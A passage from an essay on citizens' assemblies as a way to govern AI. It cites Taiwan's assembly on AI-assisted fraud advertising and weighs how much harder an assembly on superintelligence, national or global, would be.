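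Participants strongly supported making online platforms verify who was paying for advertisements. That July, within four months of the assembly, Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to do this and can make them share liability for victims' losses. The government already wanted to act against fraud, so it might have passed a similar law anyway. But the assembly showed that ordinary people could agree on specific rules for AI-assisted fraud.

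Superintelligence would be a much harder subject for an assembly than fraudulent advertising. Almost everyone opposes fraud, and one country can regulate the advertisements its citizens see. An assembly on superintelligence would have to choose among experts who disagree about basic facts, and companies won't publish some of the best evidence. Its members couldn't speak for people who haven't been born, although they could recommend limits that later generations would be free to change.

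A national assembly would also leave out most of the people at risk. But a global assembly of 1,000 people, chosen in proportion to population, would have only about 40 American members. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, would then have to take advice from a group made up almost entirely of foreigners.
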